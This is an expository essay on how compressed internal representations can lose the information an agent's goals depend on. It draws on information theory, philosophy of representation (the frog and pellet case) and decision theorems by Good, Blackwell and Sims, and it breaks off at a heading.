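# Compressed representations and the loss of information an agent's goals depend on

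## Simplified models and the goals they serve

A compressed representation is an internal state that treats some situations as the same even though they differ in the world or in the agent's input. Every agent with finite memory or attention acts on one, whether it is an animal, a person, a firm or a computer program. Compression often does no harm, because most of the detail in the world is irrelevant to the agent's goal. But sometimes it removes information the goal depends on, and then the agent can act badly even if it reasons correctly from what remains.

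*I am, myself, a lossy compression*, by Conklin, gives two examples from biology of very severe compressions that work. The visual system of a giant clam reduces its surroundings to two categories, movement and no movement, which is enough for the clam to slam shut when a predator swims by. The clam presumably closes for harmless swimmers too, but a needless closing does it little harm. Vervet monkeys sort their predators into eagle, snake and leopard, so a single call is enough for the others to know which one is coming. Context compaction is a present-day instance of the same thing. Software replaces a language-model agent's earlier history with a shorter version, usually a summary, so that work can continue.

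### From situations to internal states

The simplifying part of a model is a function φ that maps a situation s to the agent's internal state z = φ(s). *Markov state abstractions*, a paper on how machines learn to make decisions, uses a φ that maps rich sensor observations to simpler states made for the problem at hand, each of which may represent a potentially infinite number of observations. Simplifying is attractive because the agent can apply whatever it learns about z at once to every situation that φ maps to z.

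Merging, which computer scientists also call aliasing, means giving two different situations the same internal state:

φ(s₁) = φ(s₂), although s₁ ≠ s₂

Once two situations are compressed into the same representation z, the agent must treat them alike, because its thinking starts from z and cannot recover the difference. In *Efficient Data Compression in Perception and Perceptual Memory*, Bates and Jacobs (2020) explain why an agent with low capacity cannot avoid such mergers, and they use memory for plants to illustrate which ones do little harm. Mistaking one edible plant for another does almost no harm, but mistaking a poisonous plant for an edible one can be very harmful. Someone with limited memory therefore does best to blur the edible plants together and use the available precision to distinguish edible plants from poisonous ones.

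A representation is sufficient for a goal if the agent can still choose as well from z as it could from the full information. Let u(a, s) be the payoff from action a in situation s, let π be a rule that picks an action from the internal state, and let E stand for the average over situations. Sufficiency is then the equation

max over π of E[ u(π(φ(s)), s) ] = E[ max over a of u(a, s) ]

The left side is the best average payoff an agent can get with only z, and the right side is the best it can get with s itself. The left side can never exceed the right, and information is goal-relevant if losing it lowers the left side. Because the equation includes u, a representation can be sufficient only for a stated goal or set of goals.

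Engineers face this problem whenever they split a learning problem in two. Rakelly (2022), in *Which mutual information representation learning objectives are sufficient for control*, describes the usual split for a system such as a self-driving car. The system first extracts from its cameras, radar and microphones a representation that retains only the relevant information, then learns to act on that representation. The difficulty is deciding which information is relevant. When a representation can't be fully sufficient, how far it falls short can vary. According to *State abstraction as compression in apprenticeship learning*, compression trades off directly against the capacity to represent good behaviour.

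### Counting bits

The standard measures of how much a representation keeps come from Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the paper that founded information theory. A device with two stable positions, such as a relay, stores one bit. N such devices have 2ᴺ joint positions and store N bits. For something uncertain, Shannon's measure is entropy:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and the sum runs over all outcomes. Entropy is the average number of bits that one learns by finding out the value of X. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a foregone conclusion has an entropy of 0. An event that happens only rarely lies close to the foregone conclusion: its occurrence is a great surprise, but there is hardly ever an occurrence, and the usual "nothing happened" tells almost nothing.

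Mutual information is the number of bits that one variable tells about another, on average. For situations S and internal states Z it is

I(S; Z) = Σ p(s, z) log₂ [ p(s, z) / (p(s) p(z)) ]

The mutual information between the situation S and the internal state is zero when the two are independent, and it equals the entropy of S when each situation has its own internal state.

Rate and distortion put the two sides of a compression next to each other. *Rate-distortion theory of neural coding and its implications for working memory* defines them for memory: the rate is the average number of bits per stimulus that pass through the memory, and the distortion is the cost of the memory's errors. In symbols,

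R = I(S; Z)

D = Σ p(s) p(z | s) d(s, z)

where d(s, z) is the cost of holding z when the situation is in fact s. Rate-distortion theory looks for the code with the lowest D among those whose R stays within some limit. Bates and Jacobs stress that the answer depends on two things besides the limit, namely how often each situation comes up and what each kind of error costs. The frequencies one can learn by watching. The costs have to come from what somebody wants, and the mathematics will run just as smoothly on costs that have nothing to do with the agent's goal.

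Entropy and mutual information don't measure how much it matters to lose particular information, and Shannon intended this. He wrote that the meaning of messages is irrelevant to the engineering problem, since a communication system has to work for any message someone might send. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, concludes that a message full of meaning and pure nonsense can contain the same amount of information. This approach suits a telephone company, but an agent deciding what to remember has to consider which information its goals depend on.

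### One bit of memory and a rare alarm

Suppose an agent observes the world, stores one bit, and must then act on that bit alone. The world has two features. One is a colour, which is red or blue with equal probability and does not affect the agent's reward. The other is an alarm, which sounds with probability 0.02 regardless of the colour. The agent can continue or stop. Continuing gives a reward of 1 if there is no alarm and −100 if there is one. Stopping always gives 0.

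The colour has an entropy of 1 bit. For the alarm the formula gives

−(0.02 × log₂ 0.02 + 0.98 × log₂ 0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits

A compressor that keeps as many bits as it can will keep the colour, which is useless but fills the memory exactly, and drop the alarm, which would leave most of the capacity idle. Scoring the compressor on accuracy, another reasonable standard, also favours the colour. If it keeps the colour and always guesses "no alarm", it gets an average of 0.02 features wrong per situation, compared with 0.5 if it keeps the alarm and guesses the colour.

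What the agent earns depends on which bit it has, and also on what it believes about the one it lacks.

| The bit holds | What the agent believes about the alarm | What it does | Bits kept | Average payoff per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | It knows whether the alarm sounded | Continues unless there is an alarm | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| Colour | It knows this is missing, and that alarms have probability 0.02 | Always stops | 1 | 0 |
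| Colour | It assumes there is no alarm | Always continues | 1 | −1.02 |

The top figure is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0. An agent without the alarm bit would get 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02 if it continued, so the agent in the second row stops.

One lesson is that the amount of information in a memory does not determine its value. An agent using the memory with a seventh of the information still earns the maximum possible. Howard, a decision analyst, made this point in a 1966 essay reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson, 1984). If losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, he wrote, then news of either carries the same information on Shannon's measure. He proposed measuring the value of information instead, as the expected profit with the information minus the expected profit without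 it. By that measure the colour is worth 0 and the alarm 0.98 (for an agent that knows what it lacks).

The essay's main example shows that the value of information can be far out of proportion to the number of bits needed to record it, even when no outcome is rare or catastrophic. A company bidding for a contract is uncertain of its own cost, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and of the lowest rival bid, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2. Its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost before bidding would raise the expected profit by 1/96, while learning the rival bid would raise it by 27/96. Yet the rival bid's range is only twice as wide, so recording it to the same precision takes exactly one more bit. The rival bid is worth more because knowing it lets the company decide whether it gets the contract, whereas knowing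 its own cost only keeps it out of contracts that would lose money.

Unlike entropy, the value of information also does not always add across independent quantities. In the bidding problem, learning both facts is worth 29/96, but the values of learning each one alone sum to only 28/96. So an agent with limited memory cannot, in general, choose what to store by valuing each item separately and keeping the most valuable ones.

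The agents in the lower two rows of the table hold the same bit and have lost the same information. A loss is known if the agent is aware that the information is missing and can allow for it, and silent if the agent is unaware. Here the agent with the known loss falls short of the best possible result by 0.98 per decision, and the agent with the silent loss by 2.00.

An agent that knows its representation has lost information does at least as well on average as one that doesn't, provided its probabilities are right, because it can always do what the unaware agent would have done. Sometimes the two do equally well. If the penalty for an alarm were only 10, continuing without the lost information would yield an average of 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78, so both agents would continue and awareness would gain nothing. The break-even penalty is 49. Above that, the aware agent stops and gets 0, while the unaware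 agent continues and does worse as the penalty grows, averaging −19.02 at a penalty of 1,000. This advantage depends on having a safe option. If the aware agent could not stop, it would do no better than the unaware one.

The unaware agent should eventually learn from experience if it keeps a record of its payoffs. But it expects to earn 1 per decision, and it does in 49 cases out of 50. It has a slightly better than even chance of meeting no alarm in its first 34 decisions.

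### Four ways for information to go missing

An agent can lack information that its goal depends on for at least four reasons, which require different remedies. In each case, the agent may or may not know that the information was lost.

Losing goal-relevant information is not always a mistake, because the information may not have been worth its cost. If a device for remembering the alarm cost 1 per decision, the aware agent would do better to stop every time without it, since the device can bring in no more than 0.98. Similarly, according to the essay in Howard and Matheson, the company should not hire cost accountants to narrow down its own costs unless they charge considerably less than 1/96. If the loss is silent, however, the agent will misjudge what the information is worth. An agent that is sure there is no alarm expects to earn 1 with or without the device, so it will value the device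 at zero, when in fact the device would bring it 2.00 per decision.

Another explanation is that the compression followed a criterion other than the goal, as with the compressor that keeps the colour. Conklin gives the example of the MP3 format, which saves space by discarding sound outside the range of human hearing. An MP3 recording of a dog whistle will probably lose the whistle, even though the format works well for the human listeners it was designed for. Conklin applies the same idea to language models, whose initial training keeps whatever helps to predict the next piece of text. Adding capacity won't reliably fix the problem, because the compressor may use it to keep more of the wrong information. Instead, d, the penalty assigned to each error, needs to change.

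An agent's goal can also change after compression. Suppose the agent has stored only the alarm, and someone now offers it a prize for naming the colour. The stored bit, which was sufficient for the old goal, is useless for the new one. Bates and Jacobs cite an experiment in which Swan, Collins and Wyble changed people's goal in this way. For the first half of the session, people were asked only about the colour of the objects they had to remember. Then, without warning, they were asked about the objects' orientation. On that surprise trial, they remembered orientation less precisely, and colour more precisely, than on the trials that followed. An agent can keep enough information for several goals at once, but this takes more memory. Storing both the alarm and the colour, for example, means distinguishing four situations, which takes two bits. An agent that wanted to be ready for every possible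 goal could not merge any situations, since for any two there is some goal that calls for different actions in them.

Finally, the agent's model may have changed so that it no longer contains the terms in which the goal was stated. A model describes the world using a set of objects and variables, its ontology, and people often state goals in those same terms. Amir and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, note that research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, assumes that the reward function depends on a state representation fixed in advance. They explore the alternative, in which goals and representations shape each other. If the representation does change, a goal written in the old variables may no longer apply to anything. Suppose the agent is instructed to "stop when the alarm variable equals 1", and then learns a better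 model of the building, with temperatures and smoke densities in every room but no alarm variable. The intended goal is the same, and the new model may contain more information about fires than the old one did. But the instruction does not specify which temperatures and densities count as an alarm, and giving the agent more memory would not resolve this.

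## Philosophical accounts: when leaving something out is an error

When an agent has lost information, its state may be vague or false. Of the two agents that stored the colour instead of the alarm, one knew that an alarm might be sounding, which is vague but true. The other assumed there was no alarm, which is false whenever there is one. This distinction is harder to apply to an animal that cannot report its beliefs. A giant clam goes into the same state for a predator and for a harmless swimmer. That state is true in both cases if it means "something is moving", but false for the harmless swimmer if it means "a predator is near".

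In philosophy, the content of a state is what it represents, and a state misrepresents a situation when its content is false of that situation. So whether a merger can be an error depends on what determines the content of the merged state.

### Dretske on information and concepts

Much of this literature starts from Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). According to Martínez's *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, Dretske thought Shannon's mutual information was unsuitable for explaining representation because it is an average over all signals. To say what a particular signal represents, we need a relation between that signal and a particular state of the world. Dretske proposed a strict one: a signal carries the information that an object is F if, given the signal, it is certain that the object is F.

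A signal usually carries far more information than its receiver uses. A photograph of a cup of coffee shows that there is coffee in the cup, but also how full the cup is and what colour it is. The sentence "there is coffee in the cup" carries only the first of these facts. Dretske argued that forming a concept is like going from the photograph to the sentence, because it requires discarding information. To recognise something as a cup, a perceiver has to discard whatever distinguishes it from other cups. A system that discarded nothing would have a separate state for every situation and would never treat two things as the same kind of thing.

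Martínez, in *The Information-Processing Perspective on Categorization*, gives a small numerical model in which this happens. The model contains objects with two features, such as length and weight, whose values form four clusters. An agent with only four signals has to describe each object so that a receiver can reconstruct its features as closely as possible. The best code uses one signal per cluster, and the receiver reconstructs every object as the centre of its cluster. The code preserves four categories, each with a typical member, but loses each object's position within its cluster.

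Dretske's definition does not allow for error, however, because a signal that carries the information that an object is F guarantees that it is F. Later accounts often require only that the signal make F more probable, but a signal can make many things more probable at once, so these accounts also need a way to select which of them it stands for. Martínez (2025) illustrates the difficulty in the encyclopedia entry *Mental Representation* with a deliberately crude theory on which a state means whatever causes it. Suppose a red wall and a white wall under a hidden red bulb cause the same visual state. The state then means "red, or white under a red bulb", and is true in both cases. On this theory, merging s₁ and s₂ could never be an error, because the merged state would always mean "s₁ or s₂".

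### How function can determine content

Dretske's later solution appealed to functions. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning, while a silent one may not be. Similarly, a state may have the function of indicating red walls, and it fails at this when a hidden red bulb makes a wall of another color look red. Theories that explain content by biological function are called teleosemantics. Ruth Millikan, who gave the first full formulation in 1984, focused on the consumer of a state, meaning the mechanism that uses it. On her view, the content is roughly the condition that must hold for the consumer to do its job in the normal way. This explains why a tree's rings represent nothing to the tree even though they correlate with its age, since no part of the tree uses them.

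In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea holds that functions can come from learning and from contributions to an individual organism's survival, as well as from natural selection, so an animal can acquire new functions during its lifetime. He also holds that states which a system processes in the same way are guaranteed to have the same content (quoted in Martínez, *The information-processing perspective on representation*, 2025). It follows that a merged state can't mean s₁ on one occasion and s₂ on another. If its content is s₁, it is false whenever the situation is s₂.

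### The frog and the pellet

The standard test case is a frog that snaps at small dark spots crossing its visual field. Natural selection favoured this response because such spots were usually flies, which nourished frogs. But the frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it, because flies and pellets produce the same visual state.

One can argue that the content of the frog's visual state is "small dark moving thing", because that is what the eye detects, and the eye is working properly when a pellet goes by. On this view, the state is true of the pellet but too coarse to serve the frog well. But the frog could starve on a diet of pellets while its visual states remained true, so their content would not help to explain why its behaviour failed.

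A follower of Millikan can answer that the content is "food", because the frog's feeding system does its job only if what it catches is nourishing, so the state misrepresents the pellet. But the state is then about nourishment, which the frog's eye cannot detect. Philosophers call this the indeterminacy problem, and Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, tries to solve it by combining features of Millikan's approach with features of an earlier approach by Martínez. As Martínez summarises it, Artiga proposes that simple states represent the property that best explains why other properties occur together. For the frog that would presumably be "fly", since being a fly explains why the same object is small, dark, mobile and nourishing. On this account too, the frog's state misrepresents the pellet.

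None of these answers determines how much the frog loses by failing to tell flies from pellets. Suppose it gains 1 from eating a fly and loses 0.5 from swallowing a pellet. In a pond where 99 of every 100 dark specks are flies and the rest are pellets, a frog that snaps at everything gains 0.985 per speck, compared with 0.99 for a frog that can tell the two apart. In a laboratory tank where only 10 of every 100 are flies, the first frog loses 0.35 per speck while the second gains 0.10. If the content of the first frog's state is "food", the state misrepresents every pellet in both places, even though in the pond it is nearly sufficient for the frog's goal. If the content is "small dark moving thing", the state is accurate in both places, even though it serves that goal very badly in the tank.

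States that are wrong on every occasion are a harder case for function-based theories. Mendelovici (2016), in *Why tracking theories should allow for clean cases of reliable misrepresentation*, defends her earlier argument that these theories can't allow for certain cases of reliable misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong in the same way every time. Colour is the main example. Some philosophers hold that physical objects have no colours, in which case colour vision is consistently mistaken. A theory that derives the content of colour experience from what the experience tracks seems to rule this out before any investigation. Artiga, in *Reliable misrepresentation and teleosemantics*, replies that teleosemantics can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, that the remaining ones are no objection to it, and that it takes no problematic position on colour. The dispute matters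 for compression because a fixed φ discards the same distinctions every time. If consistent error is impossible, some apparent errors in a compressed representation have to be redescribed as true but coarse.

### Martínez's favourable points

Martínez's paper on sweet spots addresses the prior question of what makes a state a representation at all. He starts from the rate-distortion curve, which gives the lowest distortion achievable at each rate. For the toss of a fair coin, the curve is smooth, and no rate between zero and one bit stands out. With no bits, a receiver guesses wrong half the time. With half a bit, the error rate can fall to 0.11, and with one bit it falls to zero.

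He then models a world with two kinds of predator, each present with probability 1/2. Each predator has five associated properties. One is on or off at random, and each of the other four matches the first with probability 0.95. Distortion is the share of the ten properties that the receiver gets wrong. The best two-bit strategy is to take a majority vote among each predator's five properties and send the results as one bit per predator. For each predator, the receiver then assumes that all five properties are present or that none are.

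The receiver gets half the properties wrong with no bits and about 4% wrong with this code. Removing the last 4% would take another 2.3 bits. The first two bits therefore remove an average of 23 percentage points of error each, while the rest remove less than two points each. Martínez calls a point like this, where extra rate suddenly becomes much less useful, a sweet spot. On his account, a signal is a representation if the curve has a sweet spot and the signal belongs to a code close to it. A code that uses only one of the copied properties instead of taking a vote is not close enough. It gets 6.7% of the properties wrong by the model's probabilities (Martínez puts its distortion at double that of the best code).

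Even with the best code, nearly one time in five the predator differs from the pattern the receiver assumes in at least one of its five properties. The signal still meets both of Martínez's conditions, so it can leave out such details and still be as good a representation as two bits allow.

Whether there is a sweet spot depends on which errors count. An animal that uses a tree sometimes for fruit and sometimes for shelter needs to know about many of the tree's properties. If an animal has one rigid response and only one property matters to it, its curve matches the coin's and has no sweet spot. The frog's strike looks like such a response, in which case the frog's state would not be a representation and could not misrepresent anything.

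Martínez supports his account partly on the grounds that it fits cases where people already speak of representation. In the paper, he describes vervet monkeys' alarm calls as a case that people agree on reasonably widely, but in his encyclopedia entry he lists them among the disputed cases. The calls are therefore weaker evidence for his account than he suggests in the paper.

### Computational complexity as a third budget

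In his 2025 article on information processing, Martínez adds a third quantity to rate and distortion, the computational complexity of encoding and decoding signals. He proposes that representations aim at an efficient trade-off among the three. The efficient combinations form what he calls the representational surface, on which no quantity can be reduced without increasing another. Distortion here is a function d(C, B) that scores the agent's behaviour B in circumstances C, with lower scores better. It is therefore a payoff function with the sign reversed, and the signal need not contain enough information to reconstruct the original scene. *Exploring Action-Centric Representations Through the Lens of Rate-Distortion Theory* (De Llanza Varona, Buckley and Millidge, 2024) likewise starts from the information that matters for adaptive behaviour.

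Complexity gives an agent a reason to discard information even if memory is unlimited. Martínez's example is the part of the primate visual system that recognises objects. Each stage receives its information about the scene from the stage before, so, by the data processing inequality, information about whether the scene contains a car cannot increase from one stage to the next. Counting bits would therefore place the decision "car or no car" in the earliest stage. Later stages put the answer in a form that a very simple decoder can read.

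Information can also be present but useless to an agent with limited computing power. The numerals 37 and 100101 denote the same number in decimal and binary notation. The last digit of the decimal numeral gives the remainder after division by ten, but an agent given the binary numeral has to calculate it. The earlier definition of a sufficient representation doesn't capture this difference, because it lets the agent use the best possible rule for choosing an action, however complicated. A state that is sufficient under that definition may therefore be insufficient for an agent that can use only simple rules.

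Efficiency can also be evidence that a system represents something. Almost any two physical variables that interact share some information, so a correlation alone is weak evidence. Martínez cites Palmer and colleagues, who found that ganglion cells, which carry signals out of the eye, efficiently retain the information about the past that helps predict the future. This efficiency would be a surprising coincidence unless the cells were adapted to transmit predictive information.

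### Where the distortion measure comes from

Martínez claims in the earlier paper that "Shannon's theory of information is the only one we need", but that theory takes the distortion measure as given. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object to accounts of meaning that start from a utility or distortion function assigned from outside. They argue that information which helps a system achieve such a goal has meaning for the scientist who chose the goal, not for the system.

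Martínez replies in a footnote to the 2025 article. He accepts that his account is a version of teleosemantics, in which natural selection or some other process of reinforcement determines the distortion measure. He points out that if theorists could choose this measure freely, any information-processing system would count as efficient by some measure. For instance, the compressor that kept the colour and dropped the alarm is perfectly efficient if only errors about colour count.

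This answers the charge that the scientist supplies the goal, but it means that Shannon's theory is not enough. The earlier paper had already allowed that a complete theory would need functions. Mann (2018), in *Consequences of a Functional Account of Information*, defends a similar combination and argues that it is a fallacy to regard the quantity of information in a signal as irrelevant to its meaning. But the frog's indeterminacy problem remains. One distortion measure penalises the frog for missing small dark things, and another penalises it for missing food. In a pond where all the small dark things, and nothing else, are food, the two measures rank every code in the same order, so we can't determine from the frogs' history there which measure is correct.

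### Scrambling a correlation

Kolchinsky and Wolpert look for a goal that belongs to a system whatever its history, and they choose continued existence. Semantic information, as they define it, is the information about its environment that a system needs in order to maintain itself. They identify it with an imaginary experiment:

1. Divide the world into a system X and its environment Y, and choose a time span τ.
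2. Measure the mutual information between X and Y at the start.
3. Choose a viability function, which measures how well the system has maintained itself by time τ. They use the negative of the system's entropy, −H(X), because an organism can stay alive only in a tiny fraction of its possible physical states.
4. Scramble the correlation between X and Y, leaving everything else as it was, including the way the system reacts.
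5. Compare viability at time τ with and without the scrambling. The difference is the value of the information.

If birds that have hidden food in a forest are moved to random surroundings, their memories no longer correlate with where the food is, and more of them die within a year. Swapping rocks between fields makes no such difference, so the information in a rock's state has almost no value to the rock. Information can also have negative value. A mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it would do better with its senses scrambled, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert treat such information as mistaken.

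To find out which information matters, they scramble only part of it. They choose a function φ that groups states of the environment, and let the system's state depend only on the group. This is the merging operation φ from the previous section, applied here as an experiment. The amount of semantic information is the fewest bits such a grouping can keep without changing viability.

In their worked example, food is in one of five places in a row, with equal probability. The agent starts in the middle and knows the food's location, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits to specify. It can eat anything within one step, so it can immediately reach food in any of the three middle places. Merging these three leaves groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which take only 1.37 bits to distinguish. The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival. But if the agent lost track of which end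 the food was at, it could go the wrong way and starve.

A follow-up, *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023), simulates agents that search for resources with sensors of adjustable quality. Degrading the sensors has little effect on the agents' lifetimes at first, but below a threshold, lifetimes fall steadily as the agents lose more information. In this model, an observer who tested only mild compression could conclude that the agents didn't need the information, when they needed much of it.

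The scrambling test measures the harm done by a silent loss, because the system keeps reacting to the scrambled state as if it were reliable. The test can be applied to the alarm example by measuring payoff instead of viability. Howard's method put the value of the alarm bit at 0.98, assuming that an agent without the bit would know it was missing. The scrambled bit reads "alarm" at random 2% of the time, and the agent trusts it. The agent's payoff then averages about −1.00, so the test puts the bit's value at 1.98.

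Because the test works by removing correlations, it can show that a proposed merger would be harmful, but not that a system already lacks something it needs. The frog has no information about the difference between flies and pellets, so there is no correlation to remove. Detecting the omission would require giving the frog that information and seeing whether it lived longer.

The other limitation is that the agent's goal may not be survival. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function too. They reply that a viability function has to make sense for any physical system, and that an agent acting over time must almost always continue to exist to achieve anything else. This is a good reason to think that information needed for survival matters to most goals, but information irrelevant to survival can matter to a goal as well. If the alarm signals a lost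 sale instead of a fire, scrambling it may not shorten the agent's existence. The test would then count the alarm bit as meaningless, even though it is valuable to an agent whose goal is profit.

### Different verdicts on one omission

The accounts give conflicting answers about a frog that can't distinguish flies from pellets.

| Account | What the frog's state represents | Does it misrepresent a pellet? |
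|---|---|---|
| Content is whatever causes the state | Fly or pellet | Never |
| Content depends on what the eye has the function of detecting | Small dark moving thing | Never |
| Content depends on what the consumer needs (Millikan) | Food | Always |
| Martínez, if the frog's response is rigid | Nothing | The question does not arise |
| Kolchinsky and Wolpert | The mixture of flies and pellets that goes with the state | Not in the pond; in the tank, yes, if snapping there shortens the frog's life |

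Defenders of these accounts can agree about everything the frog detects, eats and does, and about how its ancestors evolved, so more observations of frogs would not be enough to decide between them. Scientific usage does not provide a clear standard either. Favela and Machery report in *Reply to Inês Hipólito* that neuroscientists and psychologists appear uncertain about which brain activity involves representation.

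Conceptual analysis also can't establish how common harmful mergers are, whether evolution favours accurate perception (which is disputed), or whether an agent must have a model of its world to act well, the subject of the good regulator theorem. It can't supply the frequencies and payoffs that made the frog's merger almost harmless in the pond and harmful in the tank. Given a goal, frequencies and payoffs, one can calculate how much harm an omission does without first deciding what the agent's state represents.

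## Theorems about a single choice: what a decision-maker can afford to forget

Decision theorists have proved general results about the harm of omitting information, without settling what an agent's state represents. The simplest results concern a single choice, in which an agent receives information, keeps all or part of it, and then acts once.

### Good on free information

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never lowers its expected utility by looking at free information before it acts. Expected utility is the average value to the agent of the possible outcomes, weighted by the probabilities it assigns them. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the proof in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

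In an example from Hosiasson's paper, a photographer is deciding whether to travel on Sunday to a country town where he can take pictures only in fine weather. Suppose the chance of fine weather is 1/2, and the trip is worth 10 to him if it is fine and −6 if it rains, while staying at home is worth 0. Without a forecast, he should go, because the trip is worth 2 on average. A perfect forecast raises his average to 5, because he goes only when it will be fine.

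Good's proof covers every such case. Let P(Hᵢ) be the agent's probability for hypothesis Hᵢ, P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) the probability of observing Eₖ if Hᵢ is true, and uᵢⱼ the utility of act j if Hᵢ is true. Define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ

which is the part of act j's expected utility that comes from cases where the agent would observe Eₖ. An agent that looks first can choose the best j separately for each k. An agent that doesn't look has to use one j for every k. The agent that looks could do that too, so

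Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal exactly when some act is best, or tied for best, after every possible observation. (Torsell requires the whole set of best acts to be the same after every observation, which is slightly too strict.)

Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if each is correct relative to its evidence. Ayer was asking about evidence we already have, whereas Good's proof concerns new observations. Good replied that our existing evidence is a kind of record, and that consulting a record is also an observation. His theorem therefore applies to memory. An ideal agent never gains by ignoring what it has stored, provided that consulting it uses no resources. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends the result to agents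 that learn from uncertain information.

The proof assumes that looking does not itself change the situation. If a company peeks at a rival's bid and the rival finds out and bids again, the company may end up worse off. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the unqualified conclusion "clearly false" and traces the problem to the proof's presuppositions. The proof also assumes that the agent's beliefs are precise probabilities. According to *Can free evidence be bad?*, the theorem does not hold for agents with imprecise beliefs under the plausible existing theories of how they should choose.

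### Blackwell on comparing signals

Good's theorem compares having a signal with not having it. The mathematician David Blackwell worked out when one signal is at least as good as another for every possible goal. He proved the result in 1951. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed its restriction to finitely many outcomes.

A signal X is described by the probability P(x | s) of receiving x in each situation s. Another signal Z is a garbled version of X if someone who saw only x could produce z from it, possibly with the help of dice. In symbols, there is a rule M(z | x), which does not depend on s, such that

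P(z | s) = Σₓ M(z | x) P(x | s)

Blackwell's theorem is that X is at least as useful as Z for every decision problem if and only if Z is a garbled version of X.

If Z is a garbled X, an agent can do at least as well with X as with Z, because it can generate Z from X and act as it would have with Z. The converse is harder to prove. *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* (2017) proves it using patterns of behaviour, which specify how often an agent takes each act in each situation, such as "travel on 90% of fine days and 20% of wet ones". If Z is not a garbled X, some pattern is achievable with Z but not with X. One can then construct a utility function that rewards this pattern more than any pattern achievable with X, so an agent with that utility function does better with Z.

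Any compression z = φ(x) is a garbling whose rule M is deterministic, so compression never helps an ideal agent, whatever its goal. Whether it harms a particular goal depends on the condition for equality in Good's theorem. Merging x₁ and x₂ is harmless exactly when some act is best after both. Suppose the forecast can be "fine", "drizzle" or "storm". Hosiasson's photographer stays at home for both drizzle and storms, so he loses nothing if his memory merges the two. A colleague who photographs lightning would travel for a storm but not for drizzle, so she would miss good pictures if her memory merged them.

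Many pairs of signals cannot be compared in this way. In the earlier alarm example, neither the colour bit nor the alarm bit is a garbled version of the other, so each is better for some goal. Blackwell's paper also introduces weaker comparisons that cover only problems with a limited number of acts. When the world has only two possible states, a signal that is at least as good for every choice between two acts is at least as good for every goal.

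Blackwell's comparison assumes that the agent knows how its signals arise, including what φ has merged. An agent that doesn't know what was merged chooses with the wrong probabilities and can lose more than the comparison implies. Compression can help an agent that misuses information, like the mutant bacterium that swims away from food.

### Rational inattention

Good and Blackwell treat information as free. The economist Christopher Sims instead proposed, in work published in 1998 and 2003, that we measure the information an agent processes in Shannon's units and treat it as scarce. This approach is known as rational inattention. In the version studied by Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), the agent may design any signal it likes, but it pays for the mutual information between the signal and the situation. With a price of c per bit, it maximises

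average payoff − c × I(S; Z)

Matějka and McKay prove that under the best strategy, no two signals lead to the same act. If they did, the agent would be putting effort into distinguishing situations that it then treated alike. Merging such signals was harmless when information took no effort to acquire, but the best strategy now requires it. Each signal therefore amounts to a recommendation of one act.

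They also derive how often the agent takes each act. If act i pays vᵢ in situation s, and the agent takes act i with overall probability pᵢ, then

P(i | s) = pᵢ 2^(vᵢ/c) / Σⱼ pⱼ 2^(vⱼ/c)

The agent usually chooses acts with high payoffs, and it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. When information is harder to obtain, it relies more on its prior beliefs.

One of their examples is a traveller choosing between a train and two buses. The traveller knows what the train is worth, but a bus is equally likely to be fast, and worth 1, or slow, and worth 0. If the traveller knows that the two buses are equally fast, one of them can be ignored. If the train is then worth 0.5 and information costs 0.25 per bit, the formula implies that the traveller should settle for a signal that leads to the better option 80% of the time.

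| What the traveller learns about the bus | Bits | Average payoff | Payoff minus cost of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A signal that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Its exact speed | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

At this price, complete knowledge is no better than ignorance. If the train is worth 0.8 instead, the traveller should learn nothing about the bus and always take the train. Knowing the bus's speed is goal-relevant, since it would raise the average payoff from 0.8 to 0.9, but it would cost 0.25. No cheaper, noisier signal is worth its cost either. If every payoff were ten times larger, the traveller should study the bus, because this has the same effect as dividing the price by ten. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets* shows that, in choices like this, an agent paying Shannon's price will typically ignore many of its options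 entirely.

Matějka and McKay justify their information cost by imagining an agent that pays a fixed amount for each yes-or-no question it asks, since the average number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy. In practice, distinctions that carry the same number of bits can take very different amounts of effort. A glance is enough to tell a red berry from a green one, but telling a poisonous berry from a harmless one of the same colour may take a laboratory. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that other measures of information cost lead to other formulas for the choice probabilities. Whichever formula is right, it can still be best for an agent to leave goal-relevant information uncollected.

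A rationally inattentive agent has to know how likely each situation is and how good each act would be in it. It always knows what it has chosen not to learn. The problem is worse when the agent's list of possible situations is too coarse.

### Small worlds

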